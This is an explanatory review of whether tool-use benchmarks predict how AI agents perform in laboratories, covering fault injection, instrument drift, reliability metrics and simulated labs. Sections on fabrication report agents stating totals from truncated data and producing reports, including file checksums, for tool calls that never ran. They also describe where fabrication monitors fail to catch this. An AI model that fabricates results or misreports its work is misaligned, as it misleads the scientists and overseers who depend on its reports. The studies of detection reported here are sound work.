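# Do tool-use benchmarks predict how AI agents perform in real laboratories?

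## What tool-use benchmarks measure and what a laboratory adds

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. A tool can be a calendar search, a database query or the control software of a microscope. Developers mostly test agents on tool-use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score how well an agent chooses, calls and combines tools. The tools in these tests are usually ordinary programs that return the right answer immediately and give the same answer every time.

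Laboratories have begun to connect language models to real equipment. Some are self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the next experiment from earlier results and automated equipment runs it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces that design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery. Laboratory equipment drifts, jams and runs out of reagent, and an agent cannot restore a sample it has ruined. Whether a high benchmark score predicts good work under these conditions depends first on what the score measures.

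### From a tool call to a score

The model only writes text. Along with its task, it receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as the name of a calendar search tool and a date. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the matching program and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request or a final answer. If an engineer replaces the calendar program with the driver for a pipetting robot, this loop stays the same for the model. That is the main reason to expect that skill with software tools might carry over to a laboratory.

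WorkBench is a current example of how the scoring works. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) describes a simulated office with five databases, including a calendar of 300 events and an inbox of 500 emails. The agent has 26 tools and up to 20 steps for each of 690 tasks. One task asks it to check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, to book a half-hour meeting at the earliest free time tomorrow. When the agent stops, a program compares the databases with the state they should be in. Only the final state counts, so an agent that books the wrong slot and then corrects it passes just like one that got it right the first time.

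In March 2024 the best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% and caused harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9%. Part of the rise came from corrections to faulty tasks and scoring, which alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% in a like-for-like comparison. Styles and Miller also note that the tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so nobody can cleanly separate skill from memory, and that a real inbox is messier than the benchmark's. They call the completion rate an optimistic estimate of reliability in actual use.

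The same design underlies *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent works for a shop or an airline while a second language model plays the customer. Each tool is a deterministic Python function, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result. The agent scores 1 if the final database matches the single correct one and its replies contain the required facts, and 0 otherwise. To make sure only one outcome was correct, Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until they were certain no ambiguity remained, and they ran each retail task more than 40 times to find the ones that still had problems. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release added to the check a list of statements for a language model to judge in each of 112 retail tasks, though only 40 of these lists contain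 any statements.

Benchmark designers have good reasons for making their tasks this tidy. In *APIFlow-Bench*, a test of long chains of requests to web services, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) require that an agent can discover every obstacle from the documentation or from a truthful error message. They argue that hidden traps reward agents that guess recklessly and punish agents that correctly conclude they are stuck. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build customer-service agents, openly trades realism for control because grading requires known answers. This reasoning is sound for software, but it means that these benchmarks deliberately leave out most of what makes an experiment hard.

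### Transfer of level and transfer of ranking

A benchmark can predict laboratory performance in two senses. Transfer of level means that an agent's success rate in the laboratory matches its success rate on the benchmark. Transfer of ranking means that models that do better on the benchmark also do better in the laboratory. Suppose two models score 95% and 80% on a benchmark, then 50% and 30% in the laboratory. The benchmark predicted their ranking but not their success rates. If they had instead scored 82% and 90% in the laboratory, their average would have stayed close to the benchmark average, but their ranking would have reversed. Deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a furnace overnight requires transfer of level, while transfer of ranking is enough for choosing between two models.

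Neither kind of transfer is safe to assume, even from one software benchmark to another. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports in *τ-knowledge* (2026) that leading models routinely pass 80% on the older domains, while GPT-5.5, the best model on the new banking domain, solves 37.4% of its tasks on the first try. Some drop was to be expected, because the banking tasks are harder by design and require the agent to search 698 documents for the rules. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) stays closer to the original material, extending an updated τ-bench with automatically generated tasks, and models that had nearly saturated the old tasks also scored lower on the new ones.

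An agent's benchmark rank can depend on the scoring software. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, found that τ-bench treats an empty reply or a malformed tool call as an infrastructure error, repeats the attempt up to three times and drops it from the average if the error persists. Under this rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such replies as failures, Qwen3.5-4B scored 28.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.3%. Laboratory work has no equivalent of these uncounted retries. The task sample, the mix of difficulty, the runtime and the judge can also change an agent's rank, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). When the top models all score near a benchmark's maximum, their ranking offers little basis for predicting which will do better in a laboratory. On WorkBench, the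 top four models are within three percentage points of each other.

### What an instrument does to a value

A database query returns the value in the database. What an instrument returns, its readback, is closer to this:

reading = gain × true value + offset(t) + noise

The gain is the factor by which the instrument multiplies the true value, and it should be 1. The offset is an error added to each reading regardless of the true value, and it should be 0. If either is wrong, the instrument has a calibration error. The (t) shows that the offset can change over time, which is called drift. The gain can drift too. Noise is random error that varies from reading to reading and averages zero.

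When an instrument with a gain of 1, an offset of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 2 measures a true value of 10, a single reading will usually fall between 9 and 13. Averaging n independent readings divides the random error by the square root of n, so 100 readings reduce it from 2 to 0.2. The offset stays at 1, so the average settles near 11, and an agent that reports 11 ± 0.2 is wrong by five times its stated error. Taking 10,000 readings would reduce the random error to 0.02 but leave the average near 11, so the agent would be more confident in the same wrong value.

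Averaging also takes time, during which the offset can drift. If the offset starts at 1 and rises by 0.01 with each reading, it reaches about 2 by the end of a series of 100, and the average is about 1.5 too high. The usual way to correct such errors is to measure a standard, an object whose value is already known. Measuring one standard shows the offset if the gain is right, measuring two shows both the offset and the gain, and repeating these measurements during the run detects drift. τ-bench gives an agent no reason to learn to do this, because reading the same record again returns the same record.

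Other differences do not fit into the equation. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys laboratories that work with gels, polymers and similar materials. Reagents there vary from lot to lot, and the same nominal recipe can give different results depending on the order and timing of the steps and on the surroundings. Much of this is hidden state, meaning physical conditions that affect the results but that the instrument does not report. The shape of a microscope's tip is another example. WorkBench makes allowance for an agent that corrects its own mistakes, but some laboratory steps cannot be undone. Feedback can also arrive only after a whole protocol of mixing, curing and ageing, when the agent has already built on the step that went wrong.

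Laboratory equipment can also fail intermittently. A gripper might slip once in fifty transfers but work whenever someone checks it. Some software benchmarks now make tools fail on purpose, and simply retrying is often a reasonable response to a software failure. At the bench, however, a retry can do damage. If a pipette has dispensed its dose but the confirmation was lost, an agent that repeats the command doubles the dose.

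### Ambiguous data and failures without a faulty part

Even data that an agent collects carefully can fail to settle a question. The usual measure of how strongly data favour explanation A over explanation B is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data if A is true divided by their probability if B is true. A ratio of 100 strongly favours A. A ratio near 1 means the data are ambiguous, and the agent should barely change the odds it gave the two explanations before.

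The average of 11, for example, could mean that the true value is 10 and the instrument reads 1 too high, or that the true value is 11 and the instrument is accurate. Both explanations predict the same readings, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many readings are taken. More readings do resolve ambiguity that comes from noise alone. If the instrument is well calibrated and the two candidate values are 10 and 12, a single reading of 12 favours the second by a ratio of only about 1.6, but an average of 12 over a hundred readings leaves almost no doubt.

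Only a different measurement, such as a reading of a standard, can distinguish a true 11 from a misread 10. If no such measurement is possible, the agent should abstain by reporting that the data do not support an answer, or ask for help. Benchmarks handle abstention awkwardly. APIFlow-Bench gives agents a tool for reporting that they are blocked, and Wan and colleagues record its use separately, but an agent that uses it forfeits the ranked score. That is reasonable when every task has a solution, but a real experiment may not have one.

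A laboratory can also have emergent failures, in which every part works as specified but the experiment still goes wrong. For example, a heater might hold its set temperature and a dispenser might deliver its set volume, but solvent evaporates from the warm vial between doses, making every concentration too high.

### How errors add up over a long run

Experiments have many steps, so even a small error rate per step can make the whole run likely to fail. If a run has N necessary steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole run succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, a 50-step run has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

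Independence is a strong assumption, and when it doesn't hold, the formula's estimate can be too low or too high. If failures share a cause, the formula underestimates the chance that a whole run succeeds. For example, if one misread instruction spoils all fifty steps in 1% of runs and nothing else goes wrong, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole run.

In Wan and colleagues' data, agents across 19 models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains, excluding chains that no model passed. Including those chains lowers the second figure to 61%. The observed rate on the long chains was 33 percentage points above the product of the rates for the separate subtasks. That gap is limited evidence of resilience, because a 20-subtask chain has fewer than 20 separate points at which an agent can fail. The median passing run used 14 calls, and the grader checks only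 the end state and those earlier states on which later ones depend. In 77% of the failing runs, again excluding chains that no model passed, the agent brought the simulated system to the correct final state and failed only in delivering the answer, so most failures did not come from an accumulation of small errors.

Unnoticed errors have the opposite effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* collects several results that are consistent with a rising risk of failure after a first mistake. In the one experiment among them, researchers planted wrong outputs in a model's history, and its later accuracy fell. The other results are observational. In one set of 2,518 recorded runs, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors, though difficult tasks may simply produce more errors both early and late. The paper also offers a small mathematical model in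 which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In this model, long-run survival depends mainly on how readily the agent detects contamination and returns to the clean state. An unannounced offset of 1 unit is one such contamination, and an agent that never measures a standard cannot detect and correct it.

A single success rate says nothing about how failures spread over repeated attempts. For that reason Yao and colleagues introduced a second measure with τ-bench, pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials on one task, the estimate for that task is

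pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. Nine successes in ten trials give a pass^1 of 0.9 and a pass^5 of 126/252, or 0.5. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the good attempt out of the pile. A chemist with one sample has no pile.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, whereas one that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The second is far easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight. GPT-5.5 still shows a gap on the banking tasks, where its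 score falls from 37.4% to 20.6% when Sierra requires all four of four attempts to succeed. On APIFlow-Bench, the 19 models score within seven points of each other if the best of five attempts counts, but their scores spread over 44 points if all five must succeed.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which covers more than repeated success. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This gives some reason to doubt that agents will perform as well in a laboratory as they do on a benchmark, even before considering laboratory instruments.

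Even pass^k overstates how reliable an agent would be in a laboratory. Repeated trials in τ-bench differ only because the language models playing the agent and the user word things differently each time; the database responds identically. In a laboratory, the instrument also varies, and the first attempt may have used up or altered the sample, in which case the second attempt is a different task.

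### How often automated laboratories need people

There is little hard data on breakdowns. Lab Manager's *Do AI-Driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* describes a proposal for seven standard metrics, including operational lifetime. The researcher Abolhasani says in it that some autonomous systems seem to have trouble with performance, precision and robustness, and that standardised reporting would help identify such problems.

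The most useful count of commands completed without human help comes from *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023). At Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, the team had five devices mix dyes, photograph the result and try again until the colour came close to a target. Their longest such run lasted 8 hours and 12 minutes and took 387 commands. They reported that most failures occurred while devices were receiving and processing commands. If each command had succeeded independently 99% of the time, a run of that length would succeed about once in fifty attempts. A 50% chance of success would require roughly 99.8% per command. The devices were therefore probably more than 99% reliable per command, unless the team made a great many attempts. But even their best run, on a task with harmless dyes, lasted only about one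 working day.

Accounts from other laboratories describe what stops the work but not how often. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials from powders, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a precursor that has run out halts everything, and the robots cannot always reset themselves. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that an alert then wakes a graduate student, who looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) describes used-up materials, worn equipment and outside disturbances as conditions that an ideal automated laboratory would handle by itself but that still require people today.

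One cause is how engineers build these systems. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) observe that current designs often assume near-perfect automation, with robot arms that rely on every object being in its exact programmed position. A small misalignment can then interrupt a workflow and cause further failures. Their remedy is a remote control that lets a person steer the arm. They tested it on three staged faults: a transfer that stopped midway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial.

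*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a platform that handles more of this alone. It recovers from device errors that it recognises. Most other faults, such as a dropped connection or a sensor timeout, clear when the software rebuilds the platform. A human steps in when the same fault occurs twice in a row.

Someone or something noticed all of these faults, but a silent failure produces no error message, so the run looks complete. *AEGIS* (2026), which concerns liquid-handling robots, warns that such a run yields corrupted data, and that the damage compounds as the software updates its model and proposes further experiments. The protocol code may pass every syntax check and still break a rule of the assay, or the robot may fail physically without logging an error. Ginsburg and colleagues counted a command as complete when the instrument carried out its actions and reported success, so a command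 could have counted as complete even if a pipette tip drew air instead of dye.

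## Software benchmarks in which the tools fail

The simplest way to make a software benchmark more like a laboratory is fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool fail in a known way to see how the agent responds. The tasks and their correct answers stay the same, so the difference between an agent's scores with working tools and with faulty ones measures how well the agent copes with the faults.

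### Faults that leave a route to the answer

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Beyond Function Calling* to build ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 everyday tasks such as adding up the calories in several meals. A language model wrote the tasks and the small Python programs that serve as tools. Most tasks need four tools. The team first confirmed that the working tools led to the stored answer. They then added one type of fault to each task and checked that the answer could still be reached, for example by retrying, using another tool or comparing sources. The agent gets ten rounds with at most one tool call in each, and its answer must match the stored one exactly.

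Averaged over the 12 models that Tian and colleagues tested, success depended strongly on the type of fault:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unexpected format, such as with added units | 58% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name | 42% |
| Execution failure | The call reaches the tool, which then times out or crashes | 33% |
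| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or contradictory results | 32% |
| Invocation error | The call loses or changes some of its arguments on the way to the tool | 26% |

Not every fault suits every task, so these averages reflect differences between the tasks as well as between the faults. Output drift is probably the easiest fault to handle because the output still contains the correct value and the agent only has to recognise it. After an invocation error, the agent may receive the result of a different request from the one it made.

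The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, completed 51.3% of all tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 41.0%. The team also ran five models with working tools on 200 of the tasks, and success rates were roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher.

The agents rarely gave up after the first failed call, and in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, they called the same tool again. When Tian and colleagues let the agents retry the tasks they had failed, ten extra rounds raised success on the 200 tasks by 3.5 to 11.5 points, whereas a short hint describing the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. The team concludes that agents can often work around a fault once they know what it is, but struggle to identify it themselves. Part of the hint's advantage may come from the instructions, which allowed agents without a hint only one retry per failed tool. The result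 still matters for laboratories, where an agent facing a jammed valve usually gets no description of the problem.

### Why faulty outputs do the most harm

ToolBench-X shows how often agents fail but not which part of a tool call is most vulnerable. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) studies this with tasks that need only one call. In one, a user asks for a metro route from a hotel to an exhibition centre, and the tool returns 9 km and 22 minutes. Fixed rules then alter the tool's name or description, the user's request, the tool's output or the reported state of the program, each at three strengths. To pass, the agent must choose the right tool, fill in the right arguments and return the expected result.

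Seven models had an average success rate of 97.9% with nothing altered. The average fell to 86.9% under light changes, 72.4% under medium ones and 49.1% under heavy ones. Success was still 91.8% when the tool's name or description changed, but it was 77.3% when the request was unclear, 68.8% when the program reported a problem and 45.5% when the output was faulty.

Faulty outputs do more harm because the agent relies on outputs for its evidence. If a tool has an odd name, the agent can work out its purpose from the description. If the program times out, the message shows that something went wrong. In these cases, the models correctly judged whether to retry 94.9% of the time but recovered the right final result only 73.8% of the time. A faulty output can look like any other result, and a single-call task has no later step to correct it.

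Success rates varied widely around the 45.5% average, and missing information did more damage than false information. Agents succeeded 14.2% of the time when information was missing from the output, 46.0% when fields were renamed or reordered, and about 61% on average when the output contained false values or competing answers.

However, some of the tasks with missing information may have been impossible. A human annotator examined 60 of them and judged that the faulty output still allowed a full or partial answer in all 20 lightly altered cases, 14 of 20 medium ones and only 7 of 20 heavy ones. The scoring still required the complete original answer, so an agent that correctly reported missing data failed. The light cases are better evidence of a real weakness, because only 23 of those 48 tasks were solved by any of the seven models.

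Faults can also occur together, as they might in a laboratory. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of medium-strength faults and found an average success rate of 44.8%, compared with 62.1% when only the more harmful fault in each pair was present.

### Rejected calls in long tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to meet a fault. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill gaps in a timetable by looking up courses and checking them against rules about cost, credits and difficulty. In one experiment, the software rejected each tool call with a probability of 10% or 30%, which imitated an unreliable network. Performance fell at 10% and further at 30%, most in timetables with many gaps or many misleading options. The experiment covered one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and only the course timetables.

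Retrying rejected calls can work almost every time for a single call and still fail over a long experiment. With a 30% rejection rate, at least one of three attempts succeeds 97.3% of the time (1 − 0.3³). But this model averaged 156 steps per task on the benchmark as a whole. If each step were a necessary call and the agent gave up on a call after three attempts, it would complete all 156 in only about 1.4% of runs. At a 10% rejection rate, it would complete them in about 86% of runs.

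### Whether the ranking survives

Scores with working tools do not predict how well models score with faulty ones, though they might still predict which models do better. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added faults to several existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Each tool call had a 40% chance of a fault, up to five faults per task. Scores fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points.

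On the 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, MiniMax-M2.5 ranked first both with working tools (64.9%) and with faulty ones (56.1%), but the order of the models below it changed. GLM-4.7 led Qwen3-235B by 60.5% to 57.9% with working tools and trailed it by 29.8% to 42.1% with faulty ones. The small Qwen3-4B-Thinking led Qwen3-8B by 15 points with working tools and trailed it by about 2 with faulty ones. Chen and colleagues estimate the random error on their smallest task sets at 5 to 7 points, so the 2-point difference means little, but the loss of a 15-point lead is harder to explain by chance.

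A model's rank also depends on the type of fault. On ToolBench-X, GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Flash by about 15 points under output drift but trailed it by 4 points when tools crashed or timed out. Someone choosing a model for a laboratory would therefore need to know which faults are common there. None of these comparisons included Claude Fable 5, which completed 97.7% of WorkBench.

### Reports of results that the agent never obtained

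Success rates do not distinguish between an agent that admits it has no answer and one that confidently gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer is worse, because it can spoil every later step that relies on it, while the admission only wastes some of the user's time. An agent fabricates when it reports a specific result that it never obtained. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured how often agents fabricate when their tools fail.

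Each of their 30 tasks requires a minimum of between two and seven tool calls, which use real files, real databases and a small local web server. The team introduced nine types of fault and tested four models in 2,100 runs with faults. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct one and graded it as correct, as an honest failure if the agent reported no result, or as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value. When two other models graded the same sample of runs, they agreed with each other 94% of the time.

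Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer in 18.9% of its faulted runs and fabricated one in 25.9%. DeepSeek-V4 did best, with 67.6% correct and 5.5% fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often, in 62.9% of runs, but fabricated an answer in 19.0%, more than three times DeepSeek-V4's rate. These two models would score nearly the same on a benchmark that counted only correct answers.

The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did. Over all four models, Kaynar and colleagues found these outcomes for five of the nine faults:

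| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The 38.3% fabrication rate includes runs in which the fault had no effect. In 17 of the 324 runs the agent never made the targeted call, and in another 84 the result contained nothing to truncate. If all the fabrications came from the remaining 223 runs, agents fabricated in about 56% of the runs where they received a truncated result.

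One of the study's examples concerns a request for total revenue. Under the rules of the experiment, such a run goes as follows:

1. The software creates a fresh folder containing the data. The correct total is $48,750.
2. The agent calls a tool to read the data. The fault applies to this call, so the agent receives only half of the rows, and no error message appears.
3. The agent treats these rows as the whole table and adds them up. The sum is 32,000, which is correct for the rows it has.
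4. The agent reports 32,000 as the total revenue across all rows.
5. The grader compares this with $48,750 and records a fabrication.

The agent has claimed to cover rows that it never saw, though it has not invented a number here. Reading the data again with the same tool would return another truncated result, because this fault persists. The agent would have to check in another way, for example by counting the rows with a tool that the fault does not affect. In 91% of the runs with truncated or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once.

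A refused call is safer than a truncated result because the agent receives an error message and has no partial data to add up, although agents seldom completed the task after a refusal. Kaynar and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only what the faulty call returned. With partial data, 35.2% of runs ended in fabrication, compared with 16.0% when the tool reported that the data were unavailable. The rates were 25% and 0% for DeepSeek-V4, but 37% and 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, so a clear refusal does not greatly reduce fabrication in every model.

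Instructing agents to report missing data and never make up a value reduced fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not help with truncated results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, presumably because the agents did not realise that anything was missing. Reasoning before each action did help with truncated results, as fabrication rose from 38% to 52% without it.

The researchers also added a monitor, which combines a stronger model with program code that checks whether the numbers in an answer match the tool outputs. It reduced fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%, but for truncated results fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor supervises an agent's steps only after an error message, and its final check would accept the total of 32,000 because the rows the agent received do add up to that. An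 automatic check of a laboratory report would have the same weakness if it only compared the report with the instrument's faulty readings.

### A dropped tool call at a synchrotron

An agent can also report a result when no computation has run. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory that produces intense X-rays for experiments. The agent, also called APEXA, calibrates an X-ray detector's position using images of a material with a known structure, then converts the detector's images into curves that scientists can analyse.

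The model's requests reach the tools through an institutional gateway, software that can drop a tool call without reporting it. When the team asked models to compare two calibrations, some returned a full report even though the commands had never run and the output files did not exist. The report included a table of detector positions, the sizes of the files, and a claim that their checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) were identical.

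Tripathi and colleagues therefore added a check in ordinary program code, outside the model. If the model's response contains text requesting a tool but no tool ran during that turn, the check blocks the answer and makes the model resubmit the request in the correct format. After repeated failures, the user receives a message that nothing was executed. Different models write their requests in different formats, so the check has to recognise these variations or it will miss some requests.

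In one run, APEXA needed a file describing a crystal's structure but could not download it. The software found that no tool had produced the file, reported it missing and did not start the analysis. Without this check, the agent might have presented a fit to a structure it did not have.

Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often models fabricated results with and without this check, so its effect on the fabrication rate is unknown. They did test separate safety checks on motor commands. In 200 trials with a simulated motor controller, code that enforced limits on position, speed and movement allowed no unsafe commands. When the same rules appeared only in the model's instructions, 15 unsafe commands got through. This supports putting safety rules for motor commands in code.

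As described, the check would miss a response that invents a result without requesting a tool, or a turn in which one tool ran while the gateway dropped another call. It also cannot establish that a completed computation gave the right answer. Tripathi and colleagues point out that some fitting programs can report success while returning a value close to their starting value. They had additional evidence for calibration. On real data, the detector distance stayed within ±0.02 mm across different exposures and X-ray intensities, and the software rejected two physically impossible calibrations.

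### How injected faults differ from physical ones

One objection to using these benchmarks as evidence about laboratories is that the injected faults are too easy to detect. A failed request to a web service usually returns an error message, whereas a drifting sensor may return a wrong value without warning. Most of the fault types in these studies do give an explicit sign of failure, including six of the nine in *BENCH2ROBUST* and seven of the nine that Kaynar and colleagues used.

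*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called ToolMaze to compare announced and silent faults directly. Its 400 tasks link several tools, and each fault is either temporary or permanent. The silent faults are normal-looking responses with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks with working tools. Its success rate fell to 49% with temporary announced faults and 27% with permanent ones. With silent faults, whether temporary or permanent, it was about 6%. When a silent fault was temporary, calling the tool again would have returned the right value, but the model seldom recovered. Software faults, like laboratory faults, can be silent, and an average dominated by announced faults will make an agent look better prepared for a laboratory than it is.

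Warning the models in the prompt about possible failures helped. With temporary silent faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to 28% and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 7% to 43%. With permanent silent faults, Claude rose to 25% and Gemini rose from 9% to 34%. The warning helped more than the fabrication study's instruction against made-up values, though the models and tasks were different. This suggests that an agent needs some indication that its data may be wrong before a rule about honesty can help.

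The objection is still reasonable, because many physical faults are harder to detect than the silent ones in these tests. An agent can see that a negative stock count is impossible, but an instrument reading of 11 looks plausible when the true value is 10. Software tests also often leave the agent another tool that works, whereas in a laboratory a change in room temperature can shift several instruments at once, so their agreement may be misleading. Researchers have begun to test agents on faults in simulated equipment and on undisclosed faults in a real microscope, as later sections describe.

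Even a reported error can be less informative in a laboratory than in a software benchmark. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen and colleagues ensured that any call returning an error had not run, so the agent could safely repeat it. A laboratory agent has no such guarantee. In the earlier example of the pipette whose confirmation was lost, the agent would have to weigh or inspect the vial before deciding whether to try again.

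Injected faults can also be far more frequent than physical ones. The colour-mixing devices at Argonne carried out 387 commands in their longest run without human help. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, each call had a 40% chance of a fault until the task reached its limit. An agent could therefore do better in a laboratory than on such a test because it meets fewer faults, and still miss most of the silent ones.

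## Simulated laboratories with built-in faults

A simulated laboratory is a program that stores the state of an imaginary experiment, such as the volume in each well or the focus of a microscope, and updates it whenever the agent acts. It is closer to bench work than ordinary software tools with added faults, because a wrong action can spoil a sample and every later reading depends on the agent's earlier actions. Four benchmarks from 2026 simulate different parts of the work: instrument screens, a robot arm handling glassware, liquid transfers that can partly fail, and the choice of reaction conditions. Two of the four deliberately inject faults.

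### Operating an instrument through its screen

Some instruments cannot be controlled by other software, so an agent has to use the on-screen buttons and sliders as a person would. *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses web pages that imitate the screens of eight instruments. The agent receives an instruction and a screenshot and replies with an action such as a click, a drag or a wait. The benchmark splits the eight workflows into 96 subtasks, such as closing a chamber door or focusing an image, and a script in each page records whether the agent completes them. Agents had two attempts at each subtask and up to 50 actions per attempt.

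The tasks in these pages are hard because some adjustments require the agent to look at the effect of each move and correct it. The instruments themselves don't break down. People completed 92% of the subtasks on average across the instruments. The best agent, GPT-5.5 with added planning software called GTA1, completed 81%, compared with 73% for GPT-5.5 alone and 62% for Claude Opus 4.5. On the scanning probe microscope, which traces a surface with a fine tip, all 12 agents failed both attempts to centre a laser spot on a light detector.

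In these tests, each subtask started from a correct state, as if someone had already done the earlier steps properly. Zou and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 run every workflow from beginning to end, ten times each. It completed 26% of those runs, and the result varied greatly between instruments:

| Simulated instrument | Success on separate subtasks | Subtasks failed on both attempts | Success on the whole workflow |
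|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray spectroscopy | 100% | 0 of 8 | 70% |
| Atom probe | 92% | 0 of 12 | 80% |
| Scanning electron microscope | 83% | 2 of 12 | 0% |
| Scanning probe microscope | 79% | 3 of 14 | 0% |
| Focused ion beam | 65% | 7 of 20 | 0% |
| X-ray diffraction | 63% | 3 of 8 | 60% |
| Transmission electron microscope | 50% | 5 of 10 | 0% |
| Light microscope | 50% | 6 of 12 | 0% |

The team attributes the low overall figure to errors that build up over a long run. Missing skills are a simpler explanation for the five workflows that GPT-5.5 never completed. Each contains at least two subtasks that the model failed on both separate attempts, and lacking one skill is enough to stop a run.

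GPT-5.5 failed three X-ray diffraction subtasks on both attempts but still completed the whole workflow six times out of ten. This may be chance, given only two attempts per subtask, or the agent may do better when it has carried out the earlier steps itself. Either way, its subtask scores were a poor guide to its performance on whole workflows in the same simulator. From subtasks to whole workflows, its success rate fell from 83% to zero on the electron microscope but hardly dropped on X-ray diffraction.

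### Liquid transfers with hidden faults

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 11 groups of tasks, including a biology laboratory that adds both faults and hidden state. This laboratory is a simulator, although the paper's abstract describes agents controlling real-world components. It has ten templates for drug-screening experiments. A random seed, a number that makes the set-up reproducible, fixes the target wells, the starting liquids, the supply of pipette tips and the condition of the equipment. The simulator then adds problems such as a blocked camera view, missing supplies, drift, delays, or an action that only partly works.

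The agent can request camera views and instrument readings, but it cannot look up the true contents of a container or the schedule of faults. Dai and colleagues describe the sequence of an experiment in general terms. With invented volumes filled in, one episode could go as follows:

1. The simulator sets up the experiment and schedules a fault for one of the transfers. The agent receives the scientific objective, the permitted operations and a budget.
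2. The agent requests a camera view and works out which wells are empty.
3. It picks up a clean tip, draws 50 microlitres from a source and dispenses them into a well. Before each operation the harness checks, among other things, that the volumes are possible, that the tip is clean and that the agent's last view is recent enough.
4. The fault takes effect, and only 30 microlitres reach the well. The agent learns that the outcome is uncertain, but not how much liquid arrived.
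5. The agent requests a new view, and perhaps a reading from the plate reader, to estimate what is in the well.
6. If it concludes that about 20 microlitres are missing, it adds that amount. Repeating the original command would bring the well to 80 microlitres.
7. If the evidence doesn't settle the volume, the agent can look again or stop. It puts the pipette in a safe, clean state and ends the experiment, and a separate program scores the run using the true state of the liquids.

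This test recreates the first section's problem of the lost pipette confirmation in a form that anyone can repeat. An agent that stops at step 7 fails the strict verdict, even if stopping was the right decision, because that verdict allows no unresolved effects. It can still keep part of its main score, because only 30% of that score depends on reaching the correct liquid state. Checking the state by camera counts for 20%, recovery from faults and efficient use of resources for 15% each, and safety and correct low-level commands for 10% each.

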